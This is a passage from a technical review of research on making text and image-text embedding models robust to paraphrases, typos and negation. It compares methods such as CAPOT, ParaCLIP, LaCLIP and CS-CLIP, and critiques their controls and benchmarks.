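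$$L_c=\max\bigl(0,\ \|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2-\|f(x)-f(x^-)\|^2+\epsilon\bigr)\qquad L_a=\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|^2$$

$x$ is the original query, $x^+$ is an altered copy, and $x^-$ is a different query picked at random. $f$ is the encoder being trained, and $f_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. $L_c$ pulls the altered query towards the original until it is closer to the original than the random query is, by a margin. $L_a$ keeps the original query near its old position, where it still matches the stored documents. Without $L_a$, ranking accuracy collapsed. A third term, which compares $f$ with $f_0$, improved results slightly further.

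A random query is usually about a different topic, so $L_c$ can reach zero while a paraphrase is still far enough from the original to change the order of the results. Campos and colleagues found no measurable effect when they used similar queries as negatives, although harder negatives are the obvious remedy.

The queries were altered in ten ways. Three produce typos by inserting a random character, inserting a character from a neighbouring key, or deleting a character. Three reword the query by replacing a word with a synonym, translating the query into German and back, or having a language model paraphrase it. The other four change word endings, insert words such as "a", or swap words.

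Typos and paraphrases disturb an encoder for different reasons. BERT-style encoders split text into familiar fragments of words, and one wrong character can turn a common word into several unusual fragments. A paraphrase consists of ordinary words in a new combination. There is little reason to expect that a repair for one will also fix the other, and the results bear this out:

| Dataset and measure | Queries | Baseline | Augmentation | CAPOT |
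|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, recall@20 | Original | 79.7 | 79.6 | 77.8 |
| | Typos | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 72.0 | 73.1 | 71.6 |
| TriviaQA, recall@20 | Original | 79.4 | 76.2 | 78.5 |
| | Typos | 72.7 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| | Paraphrases | 75.1 | 71.7 | 74.2 |
| MS MARCO, MRR@10 | Original | 32.4 | 20.7 | 25.4 |
| | Typos | 17.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| | Paraphrases | 26.6 | 16.8 | 21.1 |

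Recall@20 is the percentage of queries with a correct passage among the first 20 results. MRR@10 is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or 0 if none is in the first 10. MRR@10 is the safer measure for MS MARCO because the baseline's recall figures appear to contain a copying error. On paraphrases, one of the five training runs has 79.7% for both recall@20 and recall@100, while the other four have a recall@20 near 61%.

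CAPOT raised the scores on typos by 4 to 8 points on all three datasets. It lowered all three scores on paraphrases, although the loss on Natural Questions was only 0.4 points and the baseline's five runs varied by about twice that. Augmentation raised the score on paraphrased Natural Questions by one point and lowered the scores on the other two datasets. CAPOT's results look slightly better if a system retrieves more passages for a second model to rerank. Among the first 200 results on TriviaQA, its recall on paraphrases was 84.7%, compared with 84.4% for the baseline.

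The robustness gap alone is misleading here. On MS MARCO, augmentation narrowed the gap for paraphrases from 5.8 to 3.9 points, the smallest gap of the three models, but the score on paraphrased queries fell from 26.6 to 16.8. An average over all kinds of alteration is also misleading. On Natural Questions, that average rose from 71.6 to 75.0 with CAPOT, although the score on paraphrases did not improve.

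Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning of the query. The paraphrasing model, which was trained on *PAWS*, turned "turkey and china time difference" into a query about the time difference "in the middle of the night". The synonym tool replaced "capital punishment" with "majuscule punishment", since a capital letter is also a majuscule. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are the most likely to change what the user wanted. Such errors in the test data make the baseline look more fragile than it is, and in the training data they create false positive pairs that can erase distinctions in meaning. The back-translated queries came from a different system, yet their scores on Natural Questions follow almost the same pattern, with 72.0 for the baseline, 72.9 for augmentation and 71.3 for CAPOT. Odd outputs from one paraphrasing model are therefore unlikely to fully explain the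 results.

Compared with the baseline, augmentation barely lowered the score on original Natural Questions queries, but it lowered the score on original MS MARCO queries by more than a third. Campos and colleagues trained another model on 10 million search queries and their altered versions before the usual search training. It scored 19.1 on the original MS MARCO queries, close to the augmented model's 20.7. Both models were trained in full new runs, whereas CAPOT started from the finished baseline. Something in those runs other than the altered queries may have caused the low scores, so the MS MARCO figures are weak evidence against augmentation.

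Aligning the queries first didn't help on Natural Questions either. The model scored 75.0 on original queries and 66.5 on paraphrases, both below the baseline. Campos and colleagues suspect that the later search training erased what the model had learned about altered queries.

CAPOT's clearest advantage is its speed. On Natural Questions it took one hour on a single graphics processor, while augmentation took about 50 hours, including computing the new document vectors. Losing two points of accuracy on clean queries may be acceptable to an operator whose users mistype a lot, but these experiments give no reason to use CAPOT for users who merely phrase things differently.

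### Paraphrases written by language models

Developers now often build general-purpose embedding models from a large language model and use other language models to write some of the training data. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail. Kingsoft AI, a Chinese company, built QZhou-Embedding on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In August 2025, the model ranked first on the English and Chinese leaderboards of MTEB, a large collection of embedding tests.

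A language model rewrites each query and its matching document. It may change the words, grammar and tense, and the length by at most 15%, but it must keep the core meaning, the language and the subject. For example, "What is the best credit card for someone with no credit history?" becomes "What's the ideal credit card for a person without any credit history?" The rewritten query and document become an additional training pair.

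Even a published example changes slightly in meaning when it is rewritten. The original document tells the reader that they can apply for a department store card, while the rewritten one calls such a card a good option. Yu and colleagues use another embedding model to remove pairs whose query and document have too low a similarity score. This filter catches documents that no longer answer their query, but it can miss pairs in which the query and document have changed meaning in the same way, because they can still match each other well.

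Paraphrasing is one of three uses of language models in the project. In a second, which Yu and colleagues call augmentation, a language model writes new queries and documents on related topics, such as which credit cards a student can get. The third is generating hard negatives, passages that resemble the correct answer but are less accurate or include irrelevant material. Yu and colleagues applied paraphrasing and augmentation mainly to datasets with fewer than 60,000 examples, which produced about 5 million examples. The final training set had 11 million examples and included the training part of PAWS-X, a multilingual version of *PAWS*, so the embedding model was trained on at least some pairs with similar words and different meanings.

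The loss that Yu and colleagues use for search data may push some queries away from their own paraphrases. It is a form of InfoNCE that also treats every other query in the batch as a negative. They add the rewritten pairs to the original dataset and fill each batch from one dataset, so a query and its paraphrase can land in the same batch, where the loss would push them apart. At the model's temperature of 0.02, the push would be very strong. If a query had a similarity of 0.80 to the correct document and 0.95 to its paraphrase, the paraphrase would get about 1,800 times the document's probability, and the loss for that query would be at least 7.5. Yu and colleagues describe a mask that prevents such errors for classification data, but none for search data. How often a query and its paraphrase share a batch depends on the order of the examples, which they don't give.

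The report contains no ablation, a comparison in which developers remove one ingredient and retrain the model. QZhou-Embedding averaged 75.97 on the English tests, compared with 75.22 for the strongest earlier model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but the two differ in data, losses and starting model. Yu and colleagues write that purely structural rewording brings "negligible improvements" and give this as their reason for adding new topics, but they publish no figures. They also say that their data methods make the model more robust, but they tested it only on the benchmarks' original wordings. The high ranking is therefore no evidence that training on paraphrases reduces fragility, and the remark about structural rewording suggests that such training contributed little to the ranking.

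### Rewording the task instruction

Many recent models take a short instruction along with the text, so the wording of both can vary. INSTRUCTOR, an early model of this kind introduced by Su and colleagues, embeds a question with a prefix such as "Represent the Wikipedia question for retrieving supporting documents". The same question therefore gets different vectors for search, for finding duplicates and for sorting by topic, which lets developers specify what counts as "the same meaning" for each task.

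Su and colleagues trained INSTRUCTOR with a contrastive loss on 330 datasets. They wrote the instructions for 30 of these in a fixed format. The other 300 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with instructions in many styles. To test robustness, they wrote five versions of the instruction for every evaluation dataset and compared the best score with the worst. The difference was much larger when they left the 300 Super-NaturalInstructions datasets out of training.

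The paper concludes that varied instructions make a model robust to rewording, which is plausible. But removing the datasets with those instructions also removed most of the training tasks and many examples, including hard negatives. A fairer comparison would keep all 330 datasets and rewrite the 300 varied instructions in the fixed format.

A small difference between the best and worst instruction is also ambiguous, because a model that ignored its instructions would show no difference. INSTRUCTOR did use its instructions to some extent, since its average score rose as they became more detailed. The evidence for newer models is less encouraging. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested eight embedding models with about 50 instructions each, some relevant to the task, some meant for other tasks and some meaningless. The two tasks were finding answers to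 science questions and finding translations.

Relevant instructions generally scored higher, but irrelevant ones often did just as well. For Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the stronger models on the science questions, a string of random keystrokes was among the best instructions. On that task, seven of the eight models scored higher when the instruction moved the query's vector less, with rank correlations between movement and score from −0.59 to −0.85. A model may therefore be stable under a reworded instruction only because the instruction has little influence.

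To test whether the models followed the task they were given, Myntti and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini paraphrase every query and added the paraphrases to the collection of possible results. A model told to find an answer should ignore a paraphrase of the question. Most models returned it, which would be correct when searching for duplicate questions but is useless to someone who wants an answer.

They then trained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open model, on questions from the SQuAD dataset. Each example consisted of a question, the paragraph with its answer and a paraphrase of the question. Under the instruction to find an answer, the paragraph was the positive, and in half of the examples the paraphrase was one of eight negatives. Under an instruction to find similar text, the roles were reversed. The same two questions were therefore a match or a mismatch depending on the instruction. The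 table shows how often the correct paragraph came first:

| Added to the answer paragraphs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| Unrelated questions | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| Paraphrased questions | 1.4% | 47.0% |

On translations into the languages paired with English, the score rose from 10.2% to 56.9% when the collection included paraphrases and fell from 84.4% to 83.7% when it didn't. Results on the English MTEB tests changed little. Myntti and colleagues also trained models on the same data in the same way, but without the paraphrases as negatives. Those models didn't improve on the collections with paraphrased questions, so the negatives caused the gain.

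Pushing a question away from its paraphrase need not make search more sensitive to wording, because only the query carries the instruction. The loss separates a question with an instruction from a paraphrase without one among the results. When two users phrase a question differently, both queries include the instruction, so their vectors can both move towards the answer and stay close together. Myntti and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

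### Which experiments isolate the paraphrases

To credit paraphrases with a gain, an experimenter needs a second training run with the same number of steps and the same amount of data, but with ordinary examples in place of the paraphrases. Otherwise the gain may come from longer training or from more data. Few of the experiments include such a run:

| Experiment | Comparison | What else differs |
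|---|---|---|
| Wieting and colleagues | Word vectors before and after training on phrase pairs | Amount of training |
| SimCSE | 134,000 pairs from each of several sources | Subjects and style of the sources |
| *PAWS* | With and without about 12,000 extra pairs | Amount of data |
| Campos and colleagues, CAPOT | Before and after alignment | Amount of training |
| Yu and colleagues | None for paraphrasing | – |
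| Su and colleagues | With and without 300 datasets | Tasks, amount of data, hard negatives |
| Myntti and colleagues | Same data with and without paraphrases as negatives | Almost nothing |

Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the paraphrases, and it uses them as negatives. The experiments that use paraphrases as positives lack an equally clean control.

The missing control matters more for some of these experiments than for others. BERT scored 33% on *PAWS* after training on 400,000 ordinary examples, so a few thousand more would hardly have raised it to 85%. CAPOT did not improve the top results for paraphrased queries, so there is no gain there for a control to test. A control would be most useful for RoDR, which also improved results for the original queries, and for QZhou-Embedding, where paraphrasing was one of many changes.

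The search experiments also don't test selectivity, meaning whether queries that differ by a negation or a reversed direction still get different results. CAPOT's training could reduce it, because one of its ten alterations swaps two words in a query and the loss pulls the two versions together. This can turn "flights from Boston to Florida" into "flights from Florida to Boston", which the encoder would learn to treat as the same request.

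## Experiments that train image-text embeddings on paraphrases

A photo search system stores only image vectors, so a developer can retrain just the text encoder and keep the stored vectors, as CAPOT did for text search, provided that the new query vectors still match them. Of the three main designs published in 2023 and 2024, only the last, ParaCLIP, retrains just the text encoder. The other two also train a new image encoder.

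### Rewriting captions before training

CLIP-style training usually alters an image slightly each time it is used, for example by cropping it, but leaves the caption unchanged. Fan, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites*, varied the captions too. For their model, LaCLIP, the language model LLaMA wrote four new versions of every caption. Each prompt contained three sample rewrites from one of four sources: ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Bard, human writers, or pairs of captions that different people had written for the same photo. At each training step, LaCLIP picks the original or one of the four rewrites at random and applies the usual contrastive loss, which therefore pulls all five versions towards the same image.

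Rewriting the captions raised accuracy on ImageNet from 40.2% to 48.4% with 12 million training pairs, and from 62.0% to 64.4% with 400 million. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) later compared the larger LaCLIP model with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on the same 400 million pairs (LAION-400M). LaCLIP's search results were more stable when queries were paraphrased, with an AO@10 of 69.9 against 67.6. But it put the right photo among the first five results for only 55.5% of queries, compared with 59.4% for OpenCLIP, and its average STS correlation was 58.8 against 67.2. Different teams trained the two models, so the rewrites may not explain all of these differences.

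In one published rewrite, LLaMA turned "man driving a car through the mountains" into "A man confidently navigating a winding mountain road with breathtaking views". The rewrite omits the car and adds the confidence, the bends and the views. If the photo doesn't show these additions, the loss trains the encoder to treat such details as nearly irrelevant.

### Building on a pretrained language model

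To test their conjecture about CLIP's limited text data, Cheng and colleagues made paraphrased photo queries from 5,000 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photos with several human-written captions each. They had GPT-3 write five rewordings of each caption "using as many synonyms as possible", and native English speakers graded the rewordings. For 4,155 captions, at least one rewording got the top grade, and the researchers picked one top-graded rewording of each at random. Because of the prompt, the test set probably contains more swapped synonyms than real users would produce.

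The training itself used no paraphrased captions. Cheng and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with DistilRoBERTa, a small language model that other developers had already tuned on a billion sentences to produce sentence embeddings. They then trained it with a new image encoder on 12 million image-caption pairs in four ways:

- In the fine-tuned version, training could change all the weights of the language model.
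- In the frozen version, the language model's weights stayed fixed.
- In the adapter version, they stayed fixed, but each layer got a small trainable module.
- In the alignment version, they stayed fixed, but six new trainable layers followed the language model.

| Text encoder | AO@10, 5,000 images | AO@10, 128,000 images | ImageNet accuracy | Image search, recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, from random weights | 50.9 | 33.8 | 29.0 | 35.8 |
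| Fine-tuned | 51.9 | 34.0 | 28.5 | 34.9 |
| Frozen | 65.6 | 52.0 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Frozen with adapters | 65.5 | 52.7 | 18.8 | 25.5 |
| Frozen with alignment layers | 68.3 | 55.2 | 29.0 | 35.8 |

The fine-tuned and frozen versions have the same architecture and start from the same weights, so the 14-point difference in AO@10 must come from the training. Cheng and colleagues think that fine-tuning on millions of noisy captions erased linguistic knowledge from the starting weights. Campos and colleagues suspected a similar loss when training their model for search undid an earlier alignment of queries.

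The alignment layers recover the lost accuracy and keep the stability. Some of that recovery may be due to size, since they double the number of layers and the experiments had no equally large text encoder trained from random weights for comparison. The pattern also holds for another type of image encoder, a ResNet-50, where AO@10 was 51.7 for CLIP, 53.0 for the fine-tuned version and 69.0 with alignment layers.

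Cheng and colleagues also tried query expansion, which leaves the trained CLIP model unchanged and averages the embedding of the query with those of three rewordings. Replacing single words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet raised AO@10 from 50.9 to 52.4 but lowered recall@5 from 35.8% to 34.8%, probably because some synonyms had the wrong sense. Rewordings from an automatic paraphraser raised both, to 53.9 and 36.7%. Averaging four embeddings would have helped much more if their errors were independent, but queries that differ only by a synonym or two share most of their wording.

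The advantage of the language model shrinks with more training data. Cheng and colleagues trained the alignment version on LAION-400M, using 40 GPUs for a week, and compared it with OpenCLIP. Its AO@10 was higher than OpenCLIP's, at 73.7 versus 68.1 with 5,000 images and 60.2 versus 51.5 with 128,000. Its ImageNet accuracy was lower (60.5% versus 62.9%), as was its recall@5 on COCO (60.0% versus 60.9%). Its average accuracy over 35 classification tasks was higher (46.6% versus 45.8%), but only because of a 38-point gain on one task, on photos of retinas. Without that task, its average would have been lower than OpenCLIP's.

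Cheng and colleagues also tested both models on COCO captions with 16 kinds of alteration and added up six recall rates, three for finding images and three for finding captions, for a maximum of 600:

| | Original | Keyboard typos | Synonyms | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 381.8 | 249.5 | 331.4 | 371.6 |
| With language model and alignment layers | 371.6 | 277.1 | 334.3 | 358.6 |

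The new model handles typos far better than OpenCLIP and synonyms slightly better. It scores 13 points lower on captions that were translated into another language and back, and it also scores lower on captions in a formal, casual, active or passive style. Its average over all alterations is higher (335.3 against 329.3), mainly because of the typos. Someone who rephrases a whole sentence may get more consistent results from this model but slightly fewer correct ones.

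### Fine-tuning only the text encoder

Kim and colleagues' method, ParaCLIP, freezes the image encoder of a pretrained CLIP model and continues training the text encoder. Web captions are full of product codes, file extensions and stray punctuation, so before training, a language model paraphrases each caption concisely into plain English. It then paraphrases the result again, avoiding the words already used. In one example, a "reversible" cake plate becomes one that "can be flipped over". ChatGPT wrote the first 300,000 pairs of paraphrases for about $130, and a LLaMA model trained on them wrote the rest. The final dataset has five million examples, each with an image, its caption and two paraphrases.

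The loss is the sum of three InfoNCE losses:

$$L=L_1(\text{image},\ \text{second paraphrase})+L_2(\text{caption},\ \text{first paraphrase})+L_3(\text{first paraphrase},\ \text{second paraphrase})$$

$L_1$ keeps the text vectors matched to the frozen image vectors. $L_2$ pulls a messy caption towards its plain version, and $L_3$ pulls two plain wordings of the same content together.

| Starting model | AO@10 | ImageNet accuracy | Image search, recall@5 |
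|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 67.2 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 63.5 | 54.8 → 58.8 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | 67.6 → 71.3 | 60.2 → 60.8 | 59.4 → 59.4 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 70.6 → 73.2 | 66.5 → 65.5 | 64.8 → 63.3 |
| OpenCLIP with a language model (RoBERTa) | 72.5 → 74.5 | 61.8 → 61.4 | 62.6 → 62.0 |
| LaCLIP | 69.9 → 73.5 | 64.5 → 64.5 | 55.5 → 58.0 |

The abstract gives the gains in rank overlap as "up to 2.0% and 5.6%", but these figures come from different models. The 2.0 is the AO@10 gain of the RoBERTa model, and the 5.6 is the JS@10 gain of OpenAI's CLIP. The largest AO@10 gain is 5.0 points.

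This experiment has the control that most of the text-only experiments lack. Kim and colleagues trained OpenAI's CLIP on the same images with only the original captions, and then with different combinations of the losses:

| Training | AO@10 | ImageNet accuracy | Image search, recall@5 | STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 65.1 |
| Images with original captions | 68.9 | 63.7 | 58.0 | 68.7 |
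| Images with captions and both paraphrases | 71.3 | 64.1 | 58.8 | 68.8 |
| $L_2$ and $L_3$ only | 70.5 | 56.7 | 51.8 | 74.5 |
| Images with original captions, $L_2$ and $L_3$ | 69.6 | 63.1 | 58.1 | 72.4 |
| ParaCLIP | 72.2 | 63.5 | 58.8 | 72.2 |

AO@10 reaches 68.9 without any paraphrases, so the paraphrases account for about 3.3 of the 5.0 points gained in AO@10 and only 0.8 of the 4.0 points gained in image search.

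Matching the images with the captions and both paraphrases, without comparing texts with each other, gets most of the benefit, scoring 71.3. LaCLIP does essentially this during pre-training. The last two rows differ only in which texts the images are matched with, and using the second paraphrases instead of the original captions adds 2.6 points. COCO queries are plain sentences, so training on plain sentences suits the test. Kim and colleagues suggest keeping the original captions where users type messy queries, as in an online shop.

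Training with only $L_2$ and $L_3$, without the image-text loss, gives the best STS score, but ImageNet accuracy falls to 56.7% and image search becomes worse than in the starting model. The text vectors are well arranged relative to each other but no longer match the images. The image-text loss prevents this mismatch, and the term in CAPOT that kept queries near their old positions served the same purpose.

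OpenCLIP trained on two billion pairs, the strongest starting model, gained less than the others and had larger losses, of 1.0 point on ImageNet and 1.5 points in image search. Kim and colleagues suspect the small batch size was the cause. They used 3,072, compared with about 32,000 in CLIP's original training. Raising it from 256 to 3,072 had improved these scores, but they didn't have the resources to go higher. Another possible reason is that the extra training pairs came from LAION-400M. The OpenCLIP models had already trained on LAION data, while most of the pairs were probably new to OpenAI's CLIP. There is no ablation for OpenCLIP that would settle this.

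Every figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths mean little. GPT-3 wrote the test paraphrases, and ChatGPT wrote or inspired all the training ones. If the two models tend to use the same synonyms, the gain would be smaller for queries written by people.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the models could distinguish captions that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". Guessing between the two captions would give 50% accuracy. ParaCLIP raised the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 59.7% to 60.7% and that of the larger OpenCLIP from 45.0% to 58.8%. Both models still chose the wrong caption about four times in ten.

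*Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) uses a loss between captions and paraphrases in READ-CLIP, a method meant to improve scores on such tests. One paraphrase per caption worked about as well as five. Replacing 10% to 20% of the paraphrases with unrelated captions lowered the scores by only 1.2% to 2.0% on average. This suggests that random errors do little harm, but unrelated captions are the least dangerous kind of false paraphrase, and the experiment didn't test paraphrases that drop a "not" or reverse a direction.

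### Teaching CLIP about negation

NegCLIP, an early and often copied example of fine-tuning CLIP with hard negatives, used captions with swapped words as the negatives. Other researchers applied the idea to negation, which CLIP mostly ignores. *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024) introduced CoN-CLIP, which trains the text encoder to push an image away from a negated version of its caption. *Know "No" Better* (2025) introduced NegationCLIP, which instead trains on captions with negations that are true of the image, such as a statement that something is absent.

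In *Omni-NegCLIP*, Xu (2026) tested both models on both kinds of negation. In CC-Neg, the model is given an image and must choose its caption over one that falsely negates something visible. In NegRefCOCOg, it is given a caption with a true negation and must choose the matching image from two. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on either test.

| Model (ViT-B/32) | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|
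| CLIP | 65.7 | 57.7 |
| CoN-CLIP | 99.7 | 55.2 |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6 | 64.6 |

CoN-CLIP could have reached its near-perfect score on CC-Neg without understanding negation. The negated caption in CC-Neg is always wrong, so a model can pass by giving a low score to every caption that contains "no". That rule doesn't help when the negation is true, and CoN-CLIP does worse than plain CLIP in those cases. Xu writes that both older models fall below CLIP on the kind of negation they weren't trained for, but the table shows this only for CoN-CLIP.

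Omni-NegCLIP combines the two approaches. For a true negation, it pulls the image towards both the plain caption and the negated one, while pushing the two captions away from each other. Strengthening that push raised the score on NegRefCOCOg from 59.8% to 64.6%. But "a dog on the grass" and "a dog on the grass, with no cat" are both true of the same photo, and someone searching with either would mostly want the same results. The evaluation doesn't measure rank overlap for such pairs, which would show whether the gain in selectivity made the rankings less stable. On the test that can't be passed by spotting the word "no", Omni-NegCLIP scores a modest seven points higher than CLIP.

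Search tests for negation have a further flaw. Many photos match "a kitchen with no person in it", but the benchmark accepts only one. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, therefore had Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, judge the top result. It first decided whether the image fitted the query and then, if so, whether the unwanted object was in it. On NegBench, a set of negated queries for COCO photos, the results were as follows:

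| Model | Right scene | Right scene, without the unwanted object | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| CoN-CLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
| CLIP trained on 12 million pairs with negation | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

NegCLIP's wide lead seems to come from finding the right scene more often, which is not surprising for a model fine-tuned on COCO. The last column divides the second figure by the first, and it shows that once NegCLIP has found the scene, it avoids the unwanted object about as often as plain CLIP. All the shares in that column are high because most photos of a given scene don't contain the unwanted object. Sammani and colleagues instead attribute NegCLIP's lead to its varied hard negatives.

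On 900 shorter queries and a collection of 25,000 photos, the ranking changed. NegCLIP got 46.0% right, barely more than CLIP's 44.9%, and CoN-CLIP fell to 30.7%. Earlier researchers had found that CoN-CLIP places all negated captions at nearly the same point, whatever they negate. Sammani and colleagues show queries for which it returns unrelated photos. This is the partial collapse described earlier, and it can't be seen in the 99.7% score on CC-Neg.

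### Half-true captions

Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, found that adding a false detail to a caption often raises CLIP's score for the match with the photo, when it should lower it. They took a short, correct description from a COCO caption, added one plausible but wrong object or relation, and checked the cases by hand. CLIP scored the correct description higher in only 34.0% of cases, and in 27.8% when the added detail was a relation, while guessing would give 50%. NegCLIP reached 53.8%, and READ-CLIP, which is trained with a paraphrase loss, reached 58.0%.

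Their own method, CS-CLIP, breaks each training caption into short phrases and has a language model write a false version of each. "Horse near barn" might become "horse inside barn". During fine-tuning, the image must match the true phrase better than the false one. Kargi and colleagues removed the ingredients one by one:

| Fine-tuning on COCO | All half-truths | Added relations | Classification accuracy |
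|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 34.0% | 27.8% | 63.6% |
| Captions only | 43.8% | 25.1% | 62.0% |
| Captions and false captions | 53.8% | 45.5% | 58.2% |
| The same plus true phrases | 47.7% | 30.6% | 59.6% |
| The same plus false phrases (CS-CLIP) | 76.4% | 79.2% | 59.9% |

The model improves only when it is shown false phrases, not when it is shown more true ones. Splitting the captions into phrases isn't essential, since the score on relations was even higher, at 82.7%, when Kargi and colleagues put the same kinds of false detail into whole captions.

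Some of this success depends on which language model generates the false details. Qwen generated them for both training and this test. When Mistral generated the training phrases instead, the score on relations dropped from 79.2% to 60.4%. CS-CLIP also lowered classification accuracy by 3.7 points, though fine-tuning on COCO captions alone lowered it by 1.6.

The result also bears on ParaCLIP's choice to freeze the image encoder. When Kargi and colleagues trained only the text encoder, the score on relations was 50.6%, no better than guessing. A text encoder can place "near" and "inside" far apart, but this doesn't help if the image vector doesn't record which one is true. An operator who wants this kind of selectivity may have to re-embed the whole photo collection.

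### Measuring invariance and selectivity together

A test with only one correct caption and one wrong one has a loophole. If the wrong caption is always an edited version of the correct one, a model can do well by lowering its score for any edit. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, closed it by adding a second edited caption that is still correct. These are the scores for a photo of brown grass:

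| Caption | CLIP | After training with hard negatives | After training with both kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "chestnut grass" | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |
| "blue grass" | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |

In one example, CLIP scores a caption with the incorrect word "blue" above one with the correct word "brown". Training with hard negatives corrects this order, but a caption with "chestnut", a paraphrase of "brown", then scores below both. An ordinary benchmark would record an improvement because it would compare only "brown" with "blue".

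The full test has 56,191 images. Kamath and colleagues replaced a word or phrase in the captions for about half of them. In "cutting board next to pan", for example, replacing "next to" with "near" keeps the caption correct, while "far from" makes it wrong. For the rest, they swapped phrases. "The crouched cat and the open door" means the same as "the open door and the crouched cat", but not "the open cat and the crouched door". A model passes if it scores both correct captions higher than the wrong one. People get this right 99% of the time.

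Adding the harmless edits lowered CLIP's performance by 12.9% according to the abstract and by 14.9% according to the introduction. Some drop is expected because random scores would pass this stricter test one time in three instead of one in two. But for models trained with hard negatives, the drop was as large as 38.7%. Some of these models had also trained on captions rewritten by a language model, which didn't prevent the drop.

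Kamath and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on 591,753 captions, each with one harmless and one harmful edit. The model kept most of the gains on the older benchmarks and did better on the new test. But training on one type of harmless edit, swaps or replacements, didn't help with the other, so developers can't assume that training on a few kinds of paraphrase will help with all the others.

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) uses the same principle. It adds a second correct caption, in different words, to each image of an older benchmark. According to *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024), the wrong caption shares more words with the first correct caption than the second correct caption does, so matching words leads to the wrong answer. The dataset also tests text-only models.

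Both tests measure the two demands on the same item, but they compare captions for a given image, while photo search compares images for a given caption. A model can pass the tests and still rank photos differently for two correct captions. Suppose a photo scores 0.30 with one correct caption, 0.24 with the other and 0.22 with the wrong one, so the model passes. If another photo in the collection scores 0.27 with both correct captions, a search with the first caption ranks the original photo higher, and a search with the second ranks the other photo higher.

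Of the three paraphrase designs, ParaCLIP comes closest to a joint evaluation in search, since Kim and colleagues report both rank overlap and the dog-and-tree test. But they use different captions for each, so an encoder might be stable on the COCO queries only because those queries never depend on which object is behind which. A direct test would search with all three captions of each SugarCrepe++ item and compare the results. The two correct captions should return nearly the same photos, and the wrong one should return different photos.

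## Experiments that correct embeddings without retraining the encoder

Many operators can't retrain their embedding model because they rent it from another company or lack the training data. They can still reword a text before encoding it, or change the output vector. If they have the model's weights, they can also add a small correction inside the network.

### Rewording the input

Query expansion adds other wordings to a query. In older search engines, which matched words, adding "automobile" to "car" found pages that didn't contain "car". With an embedding model, the system can embed each wording separately and average the vectors. It still runs only one search, and the stored documents don't change.

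The average can also give some wordings more weight than others. *A Surprisingly Simple yet Effective Multi-Query Rewriting Method for Conversational Passage Retrieval* (2024) deals with search in a conversation, where "How much does it cost?" makes sense only after an earlier question. The method takes $n$ rewrites $q_1,\dots,q_n$ of the latest question, each with a score $r_j$, and searches with the vector

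$$r_1 f(q_1)+r_2 f(q_2)+\dots+r_n f(q_n)$$

where $f$ is the encoder. The idea is that the centre of several rewrites probably matches the user's need better than any single one. This is plausible as long as the rewrites don't all share the same error.

*Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes embedding-based search as more sensitive to query variations than word matching, and addresses this with better training methods. In Cheng and colleagues' photo search, expanding queries with automatic rewordings raised both AO@10 and recall@5, but a frozen language model with alignment layers raised AO@10 almost six times as much.

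Thirukovalluru and Dhingra (2024), in *GenEOL*, average more wordings and apply the method to every text, not only to queries. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model writes $m$ rewordings of the text. Some change the sentence structure, some leave out minor details, some state what follows from the text, and some are ordinary paraphrases.
2. A second language model reads the original and each rewording in a prompt that asks for the meaning in one word. Its internal vector at the end of the prompt serves as the embedding.
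3. The average of all $m+1$ vectors becomes the final embedding.

The table shows average Spearman correlations on seven STS datasets, with Mistral-7B-Instruct writing the rewordings:

| Model that computes the embeddings | Original only | With 8 rewordings | With 32 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.9 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 77.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3 | 79.4 | 80.4 |

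None of these three models was trained as an embedding model, so they had a lot of room to improve. On the same seven datasets, supervised SimCSE reaches 81.6 with a single pass through BERT, a far smaller model.

With eight rewordings, each text needs at least eight calls to the first model and nine to the second. Thirukovalluru and Dhingra measured 1.78 seconds per example, compared with 0.05 for the simplest prompt without rewordings. The gains level off after about 16 rewordings because the first model starts to repeat itself.

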